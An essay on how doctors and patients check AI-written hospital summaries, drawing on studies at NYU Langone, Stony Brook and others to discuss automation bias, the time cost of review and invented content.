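Developers and hospitals often rely on a person to correct a model's mistakes. This works only if the person notices them, and even doctors sometimes don't. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the text in AI-written summaries than in summaries written by physicians. But according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts.

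Residents may have edited the AI drafts less because of automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes. The senior doctors' findings suggest this explanation, but the study can't show how much of the difference is due to it. Residents might also have left a sentence alone because it was badly worded but harmless, or because they had no time to improve it. A hospital that measured only editing would have concluded that the AI drafts were an improvement, since fewer edits usually suggest a better draft.

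Careful checking can use up the time that a summariser is supposed to save. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports a pilot with breast surgeons in which clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough. The tool did not clearly reduce their mental workload, which the researchers attributed partly to the corrections. In the pilot that epocrates describes, five of seven physicians saved time, but the most anyone saved was 2.9 minutes, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their burnout scores fell, so a tool may be worth having even if it saves little time. But doctors who adopt one to save time have a reason not to check every sentence.

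Added content is particularly slow to check. A reader can confirm a supported statement by finding one passage that supports it, but has to go through the whole source to confirm that nothing does. If the source is a medical record with hundreds of notes, few doctors will do this for every doubtful sentence. Linking each statement to the relevant passage helps, because readers can then focus on statements whose links are missing or irrelevant. A correct definition from outside the source would need a link to a textbook.

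Unlike doctors, patients who need a simplified version often have neither the source nor the training to understand it. Spangler (2026) reports in Newsday that researchers at Stony Brook University found that AI wrote "much simpler, more concise" plans for care after a hospital stay than doctors did. This would help many patients, but simpler wording doesn't make a claim easier to verify. A reader who has to look up "urea", for example, is unlikely to spot the false claim that it makes urine yellow.

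Patients may notice mistakes in a summary that a doctor might miss, such as a disease they have never had or the wrong discharge date, and hospitals could ask them to report these. But few patients could tell that a model had invented a new dose for their diabetes drug, because doctors often change doses. A patient who believed the summary might take the invented dose.

Someone who witnessed the event has more to compare a summary with, but may also remember it differently after reading the summary. Sim, Eiger and Kohno argue that this undermines the usual reliance on a "human in the loop", for example when police officers check AI-written reports. As a precaution, the officer or doctor could write down the important details before seeing the draft. The experiment did not test this, but the notes would at least be a record that the summary could not have influenced.

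The NYU study also suggests that human checks can be useful, because the senior doctors found errors in the drafts. However, they were reviewing the summaries as part of a study. Hospitals would have to give doctors time to do the same kind of review in ordinary work, before patients receive the text. If the text is a simplified version, doctors would also have to check the explanations that the model added.
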